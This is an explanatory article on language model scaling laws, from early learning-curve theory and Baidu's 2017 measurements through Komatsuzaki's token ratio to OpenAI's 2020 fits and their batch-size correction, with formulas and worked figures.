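# Language model scaling laws from Baidu's 2017 study to the Chinchilla correction

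## Background: loss, compute and how a training budget is divided

A scaling law for language models is a formula that estimates how well a model will predict text, given the model's size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many training runs. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they train small models first, draw a line through the results and extend it to the size they plan to train.

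The two best-known sets of scaling laws disagree about how to divide extra computation between a larger model and more training text. On 23 January 2020, OpenAI published *Scaling laws for neural language models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised developers to spend most of it on a larger model and to increase the amount of text slowly. On 29 March 2022, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) measured the same trade-off and concluded that model and text should grow at the same rate. Two weeks later, in a summary on its website, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), DeepMind described the large models of the day as "far too large for their compute budget". Whether the correction could have come sooner depends on what each group measured and how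 much computation the measurements took. Explaining both requires some definitions.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's 2020 data, the vocabulary had 50,257 entries and words averaged 1.4 tokens. At each position in a text, the model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The model's loss, properly called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these values over a large sample of text, measured in nats per token.

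A lower loss is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing is not fully predictable. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text is called the irreducible loss.

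Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is their count. Both laboratories used the transformer architecture, in which most parameters are usually in matrices that multiply the vector representing each token. The rest are in embedding tables, which turn tokens and positions into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues left the tables out of N because their trends then looked cleaner, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The choice hardly matters in a large model. A transformer with 48 layers and vectors of length 1,600 has about 1.47 billion parameters outside the tables and 82 million inside them. It matters much more in a model with two layers and vectors of length 128, where the tables hold about 6.6 million parameters and everything else only 0.4 million.

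D is the number of tokens a model trains on. Most of the training runs relevant here go through their text once, so D is both the size of the dataset and the number of tokens processed.

### Power laws

A power law has the form y = k·x^p. Taking logarithms gives log y = log k + p·log x, so the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the exponent p as its slope. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by the same amount, whatever the starting value of x. In the 2020 fit, the exponent that links loss to model size N is −0.076, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, as long as text and training time are plentiful. Halving the loss by increasing model size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

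Power laws are useful for planning because they form straight lines on logarithmic axes, and a straight line is easy to extend. But a small error in the slope grows with the distance. An error of 0.1 in the exponent makes the prediction at 1,000 times the measured range wrong by a factor of two.

### Why training costs about 6ND operations

C stands for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Each addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Because the totals are enormous, Kaplan and colleagues gave them in PF-days. A PF-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for 24 hours, or 8.64×10^19 FLOPs.

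C can be estimated from N and D by counting the arithmetic operations in training. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the full derivation, which goes roughly as follows.

When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter in a matrix multiplies one number, and the machine adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. For every matrix the backward pass does two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One gives the gradient for the matrix's own parameters, so that the optimizer (the algorithm that changes them) knows which way to move them. The other gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to compute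 its own. Each costs two operations per parameter per token, so the backward pass costs four and the whole cycle six. Over N parameters and D tokens,

C ≈ 6ND.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, the backward pass usually takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, but it takes about the same amount in a network's first layer and up to three times as much when very little data goes through at once. The formula also omits the compute for attention, in which a transformer compares the tokens of a passage with one another, because these comparisons use no parameters. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for computer code, puts this extra compute at 6SdL operations per token, where S is the length of the passage, d the length of the vectors and L the number of layers. For the 48-layer transformer above, reading passages of 1,024 tokens, this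 adds about 5%.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the approximation by counting every operation for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND, where N includes the embedding tables.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15×10^23 FLOPs, or 3,650 PF-days. The same compute could have trained a model of 35 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens.

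### Dividing a budget

A developer usually knows C in advance, from the number of chips available and how many weeks they are free. Since 6ND must equal C, the budget fixes the product of N and D and leaves only the split between them open. The allocation problem is to choose the N and D that minimise the loss L(N, D) while 6ND = C. The compute-optimal choice lies between a model too small to make use of all its training text and one so large that the budget runs out before it has been trained on enough text.

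A laboratory can find the best model size N at several compute budgets C and plot N against C on logarithmic axes. If the points fall on a line, its slope is the allocation exponent a, and N_opt ∝ C^a. The number of training tokens D is C/(6N), so it grows as C^(1−a). The 2020 study put a at 0.73, and the 2022 study put it near 0.5.

The small difference between those exponents has a large effect as compute grows. With 100 times more compute, a developer using an exponent of 0.73 would multiply the parameters by about 29 and the tokens by only 3.5, while a developer using 0.5 would multiply each by ten.

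| Increase in compute | Parameters, a = 0.73 | Tokens, a = 0.73 | Parameters, a = 0.5 | Tokens, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | ×5.4 | ×1.9 | ×3.2 | ×3.2 |
| 100 times | ×29 | ×3.5 | ×10 | ×10 |
| 10,000 times | ×830 | ×12 | ×100 | ×100 |

The token-to-parameter ratio, D/N, stays constant as compute grows if a = 0.5, but falls by a factor of about eight for every hundredfold increase in compute if a = 0.73. In the second case, the largest models are trained on the fewest tokens per parameter.

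An exponent gives only the slope of the line, and a constant sets its height. At a budget of about 1.2×10^20 FLOPs, a little over one PF-day, the 2020 and 2022 formulas both give roughly a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, if the 2020 formula is used at its paper's recommended batch size. A developer working at that scale would have had little reason to notice a problem. GPT-3's budget was about 2,600 times larger, and there the 2020 formula gives a model about six times as large as the 2022 formula does.

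The best split is also hard to locate precisely. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A moderate error in choosing the size therefore wastes little compute, but the exponent is hard to measure. The loss barely changes near its minimum, so a modest bias in the measurements can shift the apparent optimum a long way. If the bias is larger for small models than for large ones, it also changes the estimated exponent.

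### Steps, schedules and batches

One possible source of such a bias is the way a run proceeds. In each training step, the optimizer averages the gradients over a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly. The batch size is the number of tokens in a batch, so D equals the batch size times the number of steps. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens and 250,000 steps in most of their runs, for a total of 131 billion tokens per run.

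The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each step. It follows a schedule, rising from near zero during the warm-up and then falling during the decay. The standard 2020 schedule had a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at that batch size, followed by a decay to zero along a cosine curve. Much of the final improvement in loss comes as the steps shrink, so a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would have had if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss was clearly higher when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

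Batch size trades training time against compute. McCandlish and Kaplan, two of the leaders of the 2020 study, worked this out with colleagues in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Larger batches let more chips work at once and reduce the number of steps, but past a critical batch size, the extra tokens reduce it by less and less. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss. Much smaller batches use less compute but take longer, and much larger ones do the opposite.

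### Compute, calendar time and analysis

A finding about scaling can be delayed because nobody can yet afford the training runs it requires. The compute needed is the sum of 6ND over all the runs, and a laboratory must have enough hardware that it is willing to divert from other work. This kind of delay ends when chips get cheaper or budgets grow.

Calendar time is a separate constraint from compute. A machine that sustains 10^15 operations a second would take ten years to perform GPT-3's 3,650 PF-days of training, and one a hundred times faster would take 36 days. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Separate runs don't depend on each other, so a laboratory with enough hardware can train several hundred small models side by side in the time the slowest one takes. The waiting adds up when researchers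 need the results of one round of experiments before they can design the next.

The remaining source of delay is analysis. Researchers have to think of a question, decide which quantities to vary and which to hold fixed, fit curves to the losses, and decide whether to test an assumption in an earlier fit. This work uses little compute, but it can still cause delay, because a laboratory with no reason to suspect its learning-rate schedule will not do even a small training run to check it.

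These causes overlap, and the hardest case to classify is an experiment that laboratories had enough compute to run all along, but that nobody ran. It would have needed compute and some weeks of training, but neither caused the delay. Such a delay should be attributed to analysis, because an earlier idea would have brought the result forward and a larger budget would not. Explaining the 26 months therefore requires knowing how many PF-days the decisive experiments used, the minimum time they needed when run in sequence, and whether a laboratory could already have run them in January 2020.

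## 1992 to 2019: learning curves and Baidu's measurements

A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen examples against the number of examples in its training set. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the theory of these curves back to at least 1965. The slope matters most for planning, because it determines how much extra data a given improvement requires.

### Theory and early experiments

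In 1992 and 1993, Amari and colleagues derived power laws with exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2, depending on what they assumed about the task. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu reviewed and then tested this theory in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They also proved the −0.5 case for a very simple learner, which estimates how often a coin lands heads by counting past flips. Its average error after n flips is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many flips, rather than the twice as many it would take with an exponent of −1.

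At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used a power law to save computer time. They wanted to choose between image classifiers without training every candidate on a full database. They modelled the error on unseen examples as

E_test = r + b/n^p,

where n is the size of the training set, r is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the curve's exponent is −p. The error on the training examples themselves rises towards the same r from below, roughly as r − b/n^p. The difference between the two errors is then 2b/n^p, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and their sum is the constant 2r. A few cheap runs on small training sets are enough to estimate both lines and extend them.

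Cortes and colleagues tried this on a modified version of LeNet, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Training it on the full set of 60,000 digits would take three weeks. They used three smaller runs to predict that the modified network's error rate would be less than half the original's, so they trained it on the full set, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. The exponents they found were between −0.5 and −1, in line with theory, but harder tasks had shallower curves, which no theory at the time explained.

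Experiments on language used much less data than was available. In 2001, most researchers still compared algorithms on a million words of training text or less, as Banko and Brill (2001) noted in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, the two Microsoft researchers trained five algorithms to choose between often-confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, although one algorithm could not handle more than 100 million. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text and was still rising at a billion words. The worst algorithm with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million.

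The ranking of the algorithms also changed as the training set grew. A simple program that memorised neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. When learning curves cross like this, researchers who compare methods on a small training set can choose the wrong one for a large set.

### How Baidu measured its curves

In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues published learning curves for the neural networks then used for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they chose a network design with among the lowest published error rates and a dataset they could shrink by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and still use.

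1. They shuffled the dataset and took subsets of it, which they called shards. The smallest might hold 0.1% of the data, the next 0.2%, the next 0.4%, and so on, each about twice as large as the one before. A single validation set, which overlapped with none of the shards, served to score every model.
2. On the smallest shard, they trained many small versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They generally switched off regularization, which covers techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training data, so that a model's capacity would depend on its size.
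3. For the next shard, they estimated how much larger the model should be, trained a set of candidates around that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the batch size and the learning rate. They repeated this for each larger shard.
4. They plotted the best loss on each shard against the size of the shard, on logarithmic axes, and fitted a straight line. Plotting the parameter count of each winning model in the same way gave them a second line.

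Each point on a Baidu curve therefore shows the best model found at that data size, and the model changes from point to point. In the translation experiments, when the researchers held the model at 17 million or 48 million parameters, the error fell with an exponent of −0.360 or −0.300, respectively, towards a floor where the model had no capacity left to use more data. Those exponents apply only to the part of the error above the floor. When the researchers took the best model at each data size, the power law continued to larger data sizes but was shallower, with an exponent they estimated at −0.128 by projecting the curve forward.

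### The exponents

Every best-fit curve was shallower than theory had predicted. The table lists the exponents that Hestness and colleagues reported and the effect of adding data, calculated from each exponent.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 220 times |
| Language modelling, words | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
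| Language modelling, characters | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |

Suppose a word model has a loss of 4 nats per word. Doubling its training text multiplies the loss by 2^−0.066, or 0.955, lowering it to 3.82. Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much text, lower it to 2.53. Reaching 2 nats takes 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000, times the original text. With an exponent of −0.5, it would take four times the original text.

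The last column is very sensitive to small errors in the slope. The body of the Baidu paper gives −0.0656 for both types of network used as word models, but an appendix lists −0.066 for one and −0.070 for the other. At −0.070, halving the loss takes about 20,000 times the data.

The exponent also depends on how the researchers measured error, so comparing tasks requires some care. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of −0.309 for top-1 error, the share of images for which the model's first guess is wrong. The exponent was −0.488 when they counted an answer as correct if it was anywhere in the model's first five guesses, and −0.350 for cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy curve is still about five times as steep as the curve for words, so the choice of measure does not explain the gap between images and language.

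The power law covers only the middle of a learning curve. Hestness and colleagues divided the whole curve into three regions:

- In the small data region, the model does no better than guessing. On ImageNet this lasted until there were roughly 25 images per category.
- In the power-law region, each additional example reduces the error by a predictable amount.
- In the irreducible error region, the curve flattens, because some of the outcomes are unpredictable or some of the examples have wrong labels.

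The Baidu researchers saw the third region only in toy problems. None of their real datasets was large enough to reach it, so the straight lines did not show where improvement would stop.

### Whether better designs change the slope

The Baidu researchers found that changing the network moved the curve up or down without making it steeper. For word models, they compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the recurrent highway network organise that memory quite differently, but their slopes were nearly equal. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse at every data size. For character models, a different optimizer lowered the whole curve by about 5%. Two very different speech recognisers had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

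If this holds generally, researchers can do most of their exploring on small training sets, which helps anyone with a small budget. Curves with equal slopes never cross, so the design that does best on a small training set will also do best on a large one. Banko and Brill had found curves that did cross, but their algorithms were much more varied, and they did not tune them or enlarge the models to suit the data. The Baidu evidence is better controlled, but it covers only one or two designs per task and no transformers, which later became the standard design for language models. Viering and Loog reviewed a much wider literature and concluded that no single formula describes every learning curve. They advised researchers to fit several and report how well the best one fits.

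The Baidu team's word models began to drift above the line at 10% of the Billion Word dataset (a standard collection of news text), and the character models at 2%. The researchers took this as a sign of poor tuning and raised the batch sizes and learning rates for the largest models, which usually closed much of the gap. They were probably right, since large models are harder to train. But if a researcher keeps tuning only when a point lies above the line and stops once it reaches the line, the fit will look better than it would after an even-handed search.

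### The best model for a fixed dataset

The second line, for model size, was also straight. The size of the best word model grew as the 0.69 power of the number of training words, or the 0.78 power for the deeper LSTM. The exponent was 0.78 or 0.92 for character models, depending on the optimizer, and 0.57 for image classifiers. With an exponent of 0.69, ten times as much text calls for a model about five times as large, and a model with ten times the parameters needs about 28 times the text.

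Data must therefore grow faster than model size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it could grow more slowly. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the two groups asked different questions. Hestness and colleagues fixed the dataset and looked for the model with the lowest loss on unseen text, regardless of the compute budget C. A model that is too small for its dataset cannot learn all its patterns, and one that is too large memorises the examples, particularly without regularization, so the best size lies in between.

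In the allocation problem, the developer fixes the compute budget C instead, and the model sees each passage once, so it has little opportunity to memorise. Finding the best model size requires comparing models that used equal compute, which the Baidu searches did not do.

If every model made the same number of passes through its data, compute would be proportional to N times D, and N ∝ D^0.69 would imply N ∝ C^0.41. This exponent is below the 2022 value of about 0.5 and far below OpenAI's 0.73. A reader in 2020 could have taken it as a reason to question OpenAI's exponent, but only a weak one, since the calculation assumes that the best model for a fixed dataset is also the best use of a fixed compute budget.

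### What the measurements cost

Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time. They did not convert this into operations. If each GPU sustained 5×10^12 operations a second, the total would be about 90 PF-days, or one-fortieth of the compute that OpenAI later used to train GPT-3.

Their longest runs took six weeks, and the search was partly sequential, because they used the best model on one shard to choose candidates for the next. In every domain, they reached the limits of their hardware on the largest datasets, usually because the largest models did not fit in one GPU's memory. Splitting a model across several GPUs would often have solved this, but would have required substantial changes to their software.

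Much of the compute went to searching for a new model at every data size. A study of how to allocate compute would also have needed many runs, but each could have stopped at a fixed amount of compute instead of continuing until the loss stopped improving.

### Steps towards a joint law in 2019

Three papers in 2019 came closer to the allocation problem. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the Baidu curves to estimate what it would take to reach much lower error rates. Depending on the task, they projected a need for 33 to 971 times as much data and models 6.6 to 456 times as large. For word models they chose a target of 2.48 nats per word, close to an estimated lower limit for English, against 3.37 for the best existing model. Their formulas gave 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. (Halving the existing loss, to 1.69 nats, would have meant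 going below the estimated limit, so the power law would presumably have failed before then.)

They calculated that one pass through those 77 billion words would take a single accelerator about 84 years, even if the model fit in its memory. With 1,024 accelerators and a version of the network that needed less computation, the estimate fell to 6.2 days. The character model would take about 9,600 years per pass on one accelerator.

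The same paper contains what amounts to the 6ND rule. Hestness and colleagues measured 900 operations per parameter for each 150-character sample given to a character model, or six operations per parameter per character. They could now predict the loss and the best model size from the amount of data, and the compute from the model size and the amount of data. But they had no formula for the loss of a model larger or smaller than the best size for its dataset, so they could not calculate whether a different split between model size and data would use the compute better.

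Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied such a formula. They trained networks on a grid, shrinking the model by factors of four and the dataset by factors of two, so that they had a measured error for small models on large datasets and the reverse. For each of nine image and text datasets, they fitted all the results with one equation. Leaving out a correction for models that do no better than guessing, it has the form

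L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q,

where E is the irreducible part and the other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited data. The fit also predicted larger runs well. On WikiText-103, a set of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, they fitted the equation to models with at most one-sixteenth of the full number of parameters and one-eighth of the data. Its predictions for all the larger combinations were off by 0.5% on average.

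They then wrote down the allocation problem. For a fixed number of passes, compute is proportional to N·D, so the most efficient design for a given error is the one with the smallest product. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves both the compute and the error unchanged. The larger model reduces the term A/N^p by p%, and the smaller dataset raises B/D^q by q%. These changes cancel when

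p·A/N^p = q·B/D^q.

This is equivalent to the solution Rosenfeld and colleagues give in their discussion. It follows that N^p must grow in proportion to D^q, so N_opt ∝ C^(q/(p+q)). The allocation exponent, q/(p+q), depends only on the two fitted powers. On WikiText-103 these were p = 0.56 for model size and q = 0.74 for data, which gives an exponent of 0.57.

The two smaller text datasets, fitted in the same way, give 0.70 and 0.82. The estimates therefore cover a range wide enough to include OpenAI's answer, and they should not be read as an early version of the 2022 result. The models were also small, with at most 41 million parameters for text, excluding word embeddings, and they trained on the same text repeatedly. The researchers kept the learning rate and other settings constant at every scale, which they acknowledged as a limitation. If those settings suited some sizes better than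 others, the fitted exponents would be wrong. Still, the mathematics was complete and the experiments needed little compute. By the 6ND rule, one pass of the largest text model over the full dataset takes about 2.5×10^16 operations, or 25 seconds on a machine that performs 10^15 a second.

The most direct attempt to address the trade-off was *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, June 2019). An epoch is one pass through the training data, and many language models of the time made tens of passes. Komatsuzaki, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed collecting more text and reading it once. In one test, a transformer with 45 million parameters made ten passes through 45 million tokens, and an identical model made one pass through 450 million. The single-pass model took 20,000 training steps to match the best loss that the other reached in 65,000.

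Because no text was repeated, Komatsuzaki could ask how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. He compared transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters by plotting their losses against compute. A small model leads at first because each of its steps takes less compute, but a larger one later overtakes it. The 45-million-parameter model overtook the smallest after 12,000 of its own steps, and the largest overtook it after the equivalent of 84,000. The middle model was therefore the best of the three for runs of between 1.8 and 12.9 tokens per parameter. The smallest was best up to 11.5 tokens per parameter, and the largest from 1.5 upwards. He took the geometric mean of the limits of the range that suited all three, 1.8 and 11.5, which is about 4.5, and advised developers to aim for 5 tokens per parameter.

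A constant ratio corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.5, and his measurements are consistent with this. Between the two crossings, compute rises sevenfold and the typical size of the competing models rises about 2.7-fold, which gives a slope of roughly 0.5. But two crossings are far too few to establish a slope, and he read the losses partway through his runs, which can mislead if the learning rate has yet to fall. His tokens were also whole words from a vocabulary of about 800,000, so his ratio of 5 is not directly comparable with Chinchilla's 20.

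Komatsuzaki's recommended ratio of 5 tokens per parameter implied that prominent models of the time should have been larger. Komatsuzaki estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2 had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter, counting repeated passes, and Google's BERT 340. The same ratio implies that the later GPT-3 was too large. With GPT-3's compute, it gives about 100 billion parameters and 510 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

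His experiments ran on a single GPU. Training the largest of the three models for 65,000 steps takes about 3.5×10^17 operations by the 6ND rule, or 0.004 PF-days. He recommended that others repeat the work at a larger scale to refine the ratio.

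## January 2020: OpenAI's scaling laws

Seven months after Komatsuzaki recommended repeating his experiments at a larger scale, OpenAI published measurements from models up to twelve times the size of his largest. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding the embedding tables. They used the results to derive a rule for dividing a compute budget and listed several caveats.

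### The training runs

The text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts that users had rated well. It contains 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens, of which the researchers kept 0.66 billion for testing. To measure the effect of less data, they also trained models on subsets as small as about 22 million tokens.

Nearly all the runs used the standard batch of 524,288 tokens (512 passages of 1,024) and the same learning-rate schedule, with 3,000 warm-up steps followed by a cosine decay to zero at step 250,000. A full run made almost six passes through WebText2. Large models needed a lower peak learning rate to keep training stable. A rule of thumb set the peak at about 0.0013 for a model with a million parameters and 0.00035 for one with a billion.

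This recipe needed only one run per model size, because a run produces a loss at every step and so gives an estimate of that model's loss at every training budget up to the end of the run. But the intermediate losses came from models partway through a 250,000-step learning rate schedule. At step 10,000, the learning rate was still at 99.8% of its peak.

Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of the models while holding their size fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. Since shape mattered so little, they could describe a model by the single number N. They also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks in Baidu's study, for comparison. These predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving within the first 100 tokens, while those of transformers kept improving through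 the whole passage.

### Leaving out the embedding tables

When the researchers included the embedding tables in the parameter count N, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. When they left the tables out, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width.

With vectors of length 512, the embedding tables hold about 26 million parameters and each layer about 3 million. Going from one layer to six multiplies the parameters outside the tables by six, but the total by only 1.5. On a plot of performance against total parameters, the deeper model therefore seems to improve far more than its extra size should allow. Kaplan and colleagues took this as a sign that the embedding matrix could be smaller without hurting performance.

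The researchers left the same part of the model out of their compute estimate. At the end of each forward pass, a transformer multiplies its final vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry to get a score for every possible next token. In a model with two layers and vectors of length 128, this multiplication takes about 16 times as many operations as everything they counted. In the 48-layer model, it adds about 5%. The smallest models therefore take much more compute to train than estimated. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) later identified this underestimate as one cause of the disagreement with DeepMind.

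### Four fitted laws

The first law describes models that train until they have almost stopped improving, on enough text to avoid memorising it:

L(N) = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076.

The scaling law for model size gives a loss of about 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 0.84.

For the second law, Kaplan and colleagues trained one large model, with 708 million parameters, on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell:

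L(D) = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095.

Training on ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 0.80. The large constants in the two formulas are the values of N and D at which the fitted loss would be 1 nat. They depend on the vocabulary, so they have no fundamental meaning.

A third law covers models that are short of both parameters and text:

L(N, D) = [(6.4×10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8×10^13 / D]^0.103.

The second term vanishes with unlimited text, leaving a power law in N, and the first vanishes with unlimited parameters, leaving a power law in D. The constants differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers fitted them all together. The fit was excellent except on the smallest subset, where one pass through the data took only 40 steps.

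This equation has no term for irreducible loss, unlike the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a few months earlier. Kaplan and colleagues knew that a real model's loss must level off above zero, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

They used the third law to estimate how much text a model needs before overfitting (doing worse on new text because it has memorised its training text) becomes noticeable. They set the threshold at 0.02 nats, about the difference between two runs that start from different random numbers. The answer was

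D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74.

A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens by this rule, and a model eight times as large needs roughly five times as many. D means distinct text, which the model may read several times. Like Baidu's measurements, the rule applies to training on a limited dataset, and the researchers warned that following it would not usually make the best use of compute.

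The fourth law describes how the loss falls during training when text is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (6.5×10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76.

S_min is the number of steps the run would have needed with a very large batch. The first term is the loss the model would approach if training went on indefinitely, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. For a model with 100 million parameters, the first term is 2.80 nats. The second term adds 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000.

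The second term does not include N, so according to the fit, the extra loss falls at the same rate per step for a model with a billion parameters as for one with a million. The researchers fitted this law to every step after the warm-up and described the fits as imperfect but "quite compelling" for such a simple equation. They warned that the law fails early in training, before the learning curves settle into a power law.

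### The critical batch size

S_min comes from the theory of batch size that McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues had published in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible text, and its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. When the batch is small, noise dominates, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. When the batch is very large, any two random batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch mostly wastes compute.

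To find where one case turns into the other, they approximated the loss around the current parameters with a quadratic and calculated the most useful step length. The expected progress from that step is

progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B).

When the batch size B equals B_noise, a training step reduces the loss by half of the maximum possible amount. The simplest version of B_noise, called the gradient noise scale, is the variance of the gradient across individual examples, summed over the gradient's components and divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

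Over a whole run, the theory gives a relation between the number of steps S and the number of training examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S / S_min − 1)(E / E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size B_crit for a language model is E_min / S_min, where E_min is the minimum number of tokens and S_min is the minimum number of steps. A run with batch size B needs 1 + B_crit/B times the minimum number of steps and 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum number of tokens.

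The derivation rests on several assumptions that the researchers called unfounded, so the experiments matter more. The researchers trained networks on various tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each batch size. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small image-compression network to at least 10 million observations for a program that played the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. In its announcement of the work, *How AI training scales* (2018), OpenAI said that even larger batches would probably be useful in future because complex tasks have noisier gradients. The language tests used single-layer LSTMs. At any given loss, small and large networks had about the same noise scale, although the large ones eventually reached a lower loss and a higher noise scale.

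Kaplan and colleagues repeated the measurement with two transformers, of 3 million and 85 million parameters. Again the critical batch depended on the loss L and showed no separate effect of model size. They fitted it as

B_crit = 2.1×10^8 / L^4.8 tokens,

so it doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. At 5 nats it is roughly 100,000 tokens, and at 3 nats about 1.1 million. It matches the standard batch of 524,288 tokens at a loss of about 3.5. The small models in the study, which had higher losses, were therefore training with batches that were too large to be efficient.

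### How 0.88 became 0.73

When the researchers took their runs as they were and found the best model size at each compute budget, they got

N_opt = 1.6×10^9 × C^0.88,

with C in PF-days. The wasted tokens distort this result. To remove the waste, they divided the compute of each run by 1 + B/B_crit, which gives C_min, the compute the run would have needed with a batch far below the critical size. The new fit was

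N_opt = 1.3×10^9 × C_min^0.73.

The correction is much larger for small budgets than for large ones, so it lowers the exponent. The table shows two points on the fitted curves. The model sizes are approximate because the raw and corrected fits give slightly different values.

| | Loss of 5 nats | Loss of 3 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model size | 75,000 | 170 million | 2,300 times |
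| Compute used, PF-days | 0.000011 | 0.085 | 7,800 times |
| Correction for batch size | ÷ 6.3 | ÷ 1.5 | |
| Minimum compute, PF-days | 0.0000017 | 0.058 | 33,000 times |

The correction leaves the models unchanged but makes the range of compute budgets about four times as wide. Model size still increases 2,300-fold, but compute now increases 33,000-fold instead of 7,800-fold, which lowers the slope from 0.86 to 0.74.

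Correcting for batch size was reasonable, and it moved the exponent towards the value that DeepMind later found. But the researchers calculated the correction and still trained the main runs at a single batch size. They also applied a relation measured on two models to the whole range of models, and said they were "not especially confident" in it for losses far outside the range they had explored.

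Later measurements of the critical batch differ from the 2020 fits. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch depends mainly on the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates their fit as a batch that grows with the 0.47 power of the number of tokens. In the 2020 fits, the critical batch of a compute-optimal run grows with roughly the 0.9 power of its tokens, so the newer relation would give a different correction. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) includes the number of steps and the batch size in the scaling law itself and reports that this reproduces earlier findings about the critical batch.

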